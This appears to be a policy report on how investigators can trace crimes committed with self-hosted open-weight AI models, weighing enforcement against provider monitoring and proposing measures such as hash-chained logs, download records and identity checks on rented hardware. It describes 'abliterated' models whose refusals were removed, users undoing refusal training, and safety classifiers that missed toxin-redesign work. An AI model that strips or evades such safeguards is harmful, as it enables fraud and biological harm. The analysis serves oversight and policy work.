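A ban is a far milder penalty than prison, but a provider can impose one without an arrest or a trial. Bans are therefore useful against people in Russia, Iran or Yemen, whom Western police would struggle to reach. They probably do little to deter a government agency, which has the resources to keep opening new accounts.

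### Three kinds of user

How much evidence remains also depends on how careful the person is. For example, three people might each use a local model to write fraudulent bank emails. One takes no precautions, one deletes the chats afterwards, and one prepares beforehand to leave no trace.

| Evidence | Takes no care | Deletes chats | Prepares to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and transcripts | Usually on the disk | Sometimes in logs, backups or memory | Probably none, unless police arrive during use |
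| The model and signs that it ran | On the disk | Usually still there | Perhaps none |
| Victims' emails and server logs | Available | Available | Available |
| Payments, hardware and accomplices | Often lead to a name | Often lead to a name | May exist, but are harder to connect |

A good forensic examiner may do as well as a provider against a careless user, provided that something leads police to the right house. Results are less predictable when the user deletes chats, and the tests by Jeong and colleagues suggest that the choice of program can matter more than the user's skill. With a hosted model, the provider may still have its own copy of the deleted chats for a while.

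Self-hosting makes the biggest difference with the prepared user. On a hosted service, this person might hide their name by using a stolen key, but the provider would still have the prompts and could disable the key and warn its owner. With a local model, no outsider has the user's name or the prompts, so investigators have to work from the crime itself, especially the money and any other people involved.

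Preparation can be expensive, however. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, estimates that the hardware to run one of the best open-weight models costs £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. Its example, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE's *China* (2026). The most common model size on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS surveyed was 8 to 14 billion parameters, at least 200 times smaller. A fraudster can run a small model at home without dealing with anyone else, but someone who needs the most capable model will probably have to deal with a hardware seller or a rental firm. As small models improve, fewer people will need a large one.

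It is unclear how many offenders are in each group. RUSI notes that most documented misuse has involved closed models, partly because the companies behind them publish reports. Some offenders may be less independent of providers than they think. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes Xanthorox, a service that was advertised as a private AI built for crime but ran on both commercial and open-source tools. An AI company could therefore see requests that Xanthorox's customers might have believed were hidden from all such companies.

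### Harm that nobody can undo

Arrests are most useful when the harm is spread over many small incidents. If police catch a bank fraudster after the hundredth victim, they protect everyone the fraudster would have targeted next. The bank may also refund the victims, and a company hit by ransomware may be able to restore its files from backups.

Other harm is permanent even when police find the culprit. The French-speaking activist combined stolen records into a search engine and published a version that let people search by name for individuals connected to a political movement. Once others have copied that information, an arrest can't make it private again.

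A biological attack could be far worse, because many people might die before anyone knew there had been a crime. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Investigators might then never look for the attacker's computer. The threat of punishment would also do little to deter someone who expected to die in the attack. Attribution would still have some value, because it could prevent a second release.

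The current danger is uncertain. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* also reports that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

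Anthropic's biological cases show how interruption can limit the help a user gets from a model, though the company does not regard them as evidence of an imminent threat or claim that the scientists involved meant any harm. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, but classifiers on the stronger models limited the work to two of Anthropic's weakest. The company estimates that these provided mainly clerical help. A forensic examiner who found the same conversations a year later could not have limited that help.

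The classifiers have limits too. Two other researchers redesigned toxins largely without interference, because the classifier covers known biological weapons and the same work could lead to new medicines. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

### The argument over open weights

One argument for relying on police and existing defences is that most AI-assisted attacks are ordinary. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and phishing, and exploited devices without the latest security updates. Defenders can deal with all of these without knowing where the model ran, and the FortiGate attacker's notes recorded many failures against updated systems. Police also investigate fraud even though no company monitors the word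 processors that fraudsters use.

On this view, what matters is how much harm open-weight models add to what would have happened anyway. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani asked how far existing defences against voice-cloning scams would also cover new scams made with AI. The British government takes a similar approach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament in January that regulation should apply at the point where people use AI.

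Restrictions would also have drawbacks. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted in 2024 that open-weight models let people work without sharing their data with another company. This privacy can protect a hospital's patients, even though it also hinders investigators. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open models support research, make AI more transparent and reduce the power of a few large companies. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but argues that restrictions might favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

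Not all supporters of open weights think the present arrangements are enough. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation across society could reduce the risks. Sites that distribute models could also help, since many people get their models from the same few sites.

So far, those sites have not prevented the spread of models without safeguards. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Their weights have been changed to stop them refusing requests. Even if Hugging Face removed them all, people who had already downloaded them would still have copies.

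The main counterargument is that nobody can recall a model after its release and users can bypass its built-in safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns. RUSI gives the contrasting example of Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to the model, and the company could do so because it alone had the weights. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, people with copies could have kept using it.

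Open-weight models can also go unmonitored when they run on a company's servers. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent companies that host such models. None described a mandatory safety classifier for every prompt and answer, so a determined offender may not need to self-host to avoid one. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also found significant gaps in the European Union's rules for these models. In October 2026, CBS News reported the same concerns in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

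Much now depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

This delay makes monitoring useful even against people who will eventually use a local model. If a provider sees someone use its strongest model for a new kind of attack and warns others, defenders may have several months to prepare before an open model can do the same thing. Such warnings become less useful as the delay gets shorter.

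For fraud and most hacking, a few months may be enough to change a login system or update vulnerable software, and police can pursue whoever gets through. The case for relying on enforcement is therefore reasonable for those crimes, even though the chance of punishment is low. It is much weaker for biological weapons. The institute measured the gap only for hacking, so it could be different in biology. But the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, so a warning of four to seven months would not have been long enough.

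## Which measures could restore some of the lost visibility?

The main proposals would improve the records kept by companies that supply models and hardware, or on machines that an organisation manages. None would make it possible for an outsider to see what a person types into a model on a disconnected computer.

| Measure | Who would act | What investigators would gain | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
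| Tamper-evident logs | Software makers and employers | Prompts, replies and times that are hard to alter later | Computers and servers that an organisation manages |
| Download records | Sites that distribute models | A date, and perhaps an account | Wherever the user downloaded the model |
| Customer checks | Firms that rent out processors | A verified name | Rented hardware |
| Warnings to owners | Scanning companies, cloud firms and internet providers | A saved server log | Somebody else's server |
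| Incident reports | Victims, hosting firms and AI developers | Links between cases | Any deployment, once someone notices harm |
| Shared hashes and attack signatures | Forensic laboratories and security companies | Faster identification of models and tools | Any machine that investigators can examine |

When a local client connects to a hosted model, the AI company may already have the most useful records, so these measures would add less.

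### Logs that are hard to alter

Murtuza recommends that the makers of Ollama and LM Studio offer organisations an optional log of every login, model load, request, prompt and reply. To expose tampering, the program would chain the entries together with hashes:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

In a hash chain, each log entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash, using a function such as SHA-256. Suppose an employee asks a company's local model for a fraudulent bank email, and the request becomes entry 40 of 100. If the employee later changes the logged prompt to something harmless, the stored hash for entry 40 no longer matches. Correcting that hash makes the hash for entry 41 wrong, and so on to the end. The employee would have to recompute 61 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The chain alone therefore gives little protection against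 someone who controls the machine.

A hash-chained log is much more useful as evidence if somebody else has a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the program sends the hash of entry 100 to the company's security team at 18:00. If an employee rewrites any of those 100 entries at 19:00, the new hash won't match the team's copy. The team doesn't need to receive any prompts, so this reduces privacy very little. But a matching hash proves only that those entries haven't changed since 18:00. It doesn't prove that the log was complete, and it doesn't cover a model that the employee ran in another program.

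A log on a suspect's own machine is weaker evidence than records held by a mail company or internet provider. The suspect decides whether to keep a log and may have a strong motive to delete it. The companies usually make their records before anyone suspects a crime, and the suspect can't edit them. Those records can also be wrong, but if they agree with the suspect's log, the log is much less likely to be forged.

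Murtuza did not build or test the proposed log. It would probably work best against dishonest employees, since an employer can lock the settings and copy the log to another machine. In one of Murtuza's scenarios, an employee processes trade secrets with a local model to avoid leaving traces on the network. At home, someone planning a crime would leave an optional log turned off.

Offenders could avoid a compulsory log, because Ollama and llama.cpp are open source and anyone can build a version without it. The log would also record the thoughts of millions of innocent people in detail. Murtuza writes that prompt histories can reveal more than a private diary, and a thief or an abusive partner could read them too. An optional log would avoid most of this harm but miss the most careful offenders.

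### Download records

Governments could require sites such as Hugging Face to keep download records for a fixed time, or to make people sign in before downloading certain models, such as those with their safeguards removed. An investigator could then check the download date on a suspect's laptop against a record that the suspect couldn't alter.

These records are much better for checking a suspect than for finding one. Suppose 200,000 people downloaded the model that wrote the bank emails. Almost all of them are innocent, so the list alone is nearly useless. But suppose police already have ten suspects, one of whom is guilty, and only one person in 1,000 has downloaded this model. The chance that at least one of the nine innocent suspects is on the list is about 0.9%. It would be higher if the suspects were all programmers.

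The loss of privacy falls mainly on the other 199,999 people. A site could reduce it by answering only requests about a named suspect and refusing to hand over the whole list. Deleting records sooner would also help, but investigators would lose the older ones. Either way, the records would not show copies that a determined user gets from someone else.

### Customer checks on rented hardware

A firm that rents out graphics processors could verify each customer's identity, as banks do. Investigators who traced fraudulent emails to a rented machine would then have a name to start from, even if the firm never read the customer's prompts.

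In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep details such as payment sources and network addresses. The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final. The rule would not have applied to a fraudster in the United States.

A newer American rule instead aims to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. BIS (2026), the department's export control agency, announced the rule on 15 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date it took effect. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms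 embargo, such as China.

Data centres will therefore have to find out who owns some of their customers. This could incidentally help people investigating a large operation, but the rule targets companies, not a person who rents one processor for a weekend. It is also too new for anyone to know whether it works.

Checking every customer's identity would end anonymous rental, including for journalists and dissidents, and criminals could steal the identity documents that firms collect. Checking only customers who spend more than £5,000 a month would limit the harm by sparing most students and hobbyists. It would still cover anyone who rented enough hardware from a single firm to run one of the best open-weight models, since that costs far more, but it would miss a fraudster who used a small model. A determined customer might also use a stolen identity or an intermediary, as some already do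 to open accounts with AI companies.

### Warnings to owners of exposed servers

Internet scans can find many of the servers that strangers can use, but somebody still has to reach the owners. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 Ollama servers that combined strong capabilities with an average uptime of 87%. It would be sensible to start with these, because an attacker could rely on them. Cloud companies can act on a warning themselves, but a security team that finds a server on a home connection usually has to go through the internet provider to reach the owner.

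Warnings have worked for another kind of exposed server. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory. A team led by Zakir Durumeric emailed the network contacts for one group of vulnerable servers and waited before warning a second group. Roughly a week later, operators had fixed about 40% of the first group, compared with 27% of the second.

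If warnings had the same effect on the persistent core of 23,000 Ollama servers as they had for Heartbleed, owners would secure about 3,000 more servers. The effect could well be smaller, since Heartbleed was in the news and many of its victims had professional staff. An attacker who lost one server could also move to another, but as real servers closed, attackers would become more likely to choose a decoy run by researchers.

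Anyone who warns a server's owner should ask them to copy the server's log before changing anything, because the log may contain the intruder's address. The warning could also help an innocent owner show that outsiders were able to use the computer.

Scanning can also violate privacy. Some exposed servers reveal users' content to anyone who queries them, so a scanner should check only whether a server is open.

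### Incident reports and shared lists

A victim often has only one part of the evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations when they found that they had the same stolen credentials. A shared reporting system could make such matches routine, if reports included the exact commands, times, addresses and any recovered prompts. Organisations could compare hashes of stolen keys, which would reveal a match without exposing the keys. This is safer for long random keys than for passwords, because an outsider can guess a weak password and check the guess against the hash.

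Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The duty also applies to open-weight models in this category. But when people run such a model on their own machines, its developer can report only what victims, researchers or hosting firms tell it.

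The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, will also let the AI Office order companies to keep data for the systems it supervises directly, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, so police investigating a fraud would still need their own warrant.

Shared lists of model hashes would help examiners identify files they already have. Police laboratories have long used similar lists of known software to exclude ordinary files. A list of models could cover many machines with relatively few entries, because many hosts run similar models. SentinelLABS found the same compression format, Q4_K_M, on 48% of exposed hosts, and the same three model families were the most common throughout its survey.

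The list should include a hash for each block of weights as well as one for the whole file. The block hashes would still match if someone edited the file's description, and those for unchanged blocks might still match if someone retrained part of the model. Retraining or recompressing the whole model would defeat the block hashes too.

Murtuza also suggests rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns. Security companies could write similar rules for the prompts in captured attack tools, such as the one Sysdig recorded in June. A determined user could rewrite the prompts, but would have to do so for every tool the rules cover.

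These lists intrude little on privacy if an examiner uses them on a lawfully seized disk. They would intrude far more if an operating system searched everyone's computer and reported the matches. Safety researchers would be among the first people it flagged, because they study uncensored models and attack prompts. A match should therefore be used only to identify a file, not to treat its owner as a suspect.

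### The EU's rules for open models

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Partial exemption for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Marking of generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | No open-source exemption |
| Ban on systems for making child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 | No open-source exemption, but the safeguards must be reasonable for the kind of release |
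| Automatic logs for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No open-source exemption |

The EU AI Act's documentation rules would do little for a criminal investigation, because none of the documents they cover would show who used a model. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, most developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

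The logging rules cover high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and organisations will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. A company that self-hosts a model for this purpose would have to comply, but a fraudster's email program wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

The new ban is more relevant to open-weight releases. It covers systems intended to make the prohibited material. It also covers systems that can predictably make it without significant technical modification, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. The European Union lists possible precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Only the first two affect the weights that people download, and users can undo the refusal training. The others work only while the developer controls the system.

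People who use a system to make this material are also covered, but private individuals seem not to be, because the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law can still apply to them.

### Will the marking rules help?

The Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. Providers that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to comply.

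The rule applies to the provider of the finished system, which may not be the company that trained the model. William Fry, a law firm, reports that the Commission's guidance encourages model developers to add marks even when the rule doesn't formally apply to them. For open-weight models, the first draft of the code suggested that developers build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The tests on Llama-2-7B showed that such marks often survive compression but fade with retraining.

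Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* describes another idea from the drafting process, which was for companies to keep logs or fingerprints of their output where marks were unreliable. For text from a hosted model, this could work better than a watermark, because the company could check a suspicious email against its own records. It would also mean storing some trace of everything customers generate. With a self-hosted model, only the user could keep such a log.

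A separate duty requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes and some text about matters of public interest. It wouldn't normally cover an email to one bank customer, and someone already committing fraud is unlikely to label their work.

Some open-source developers doubt that they can comply. Maris (2026), an analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines* whether requiring marking in open-source models was feasible. Maris thought it should be enough that the duty applies only when someone places a model on the market. That limit probably protects a hobbyist who shares a model non-commercially, but it protects a company less, because even a free product can be on the market.
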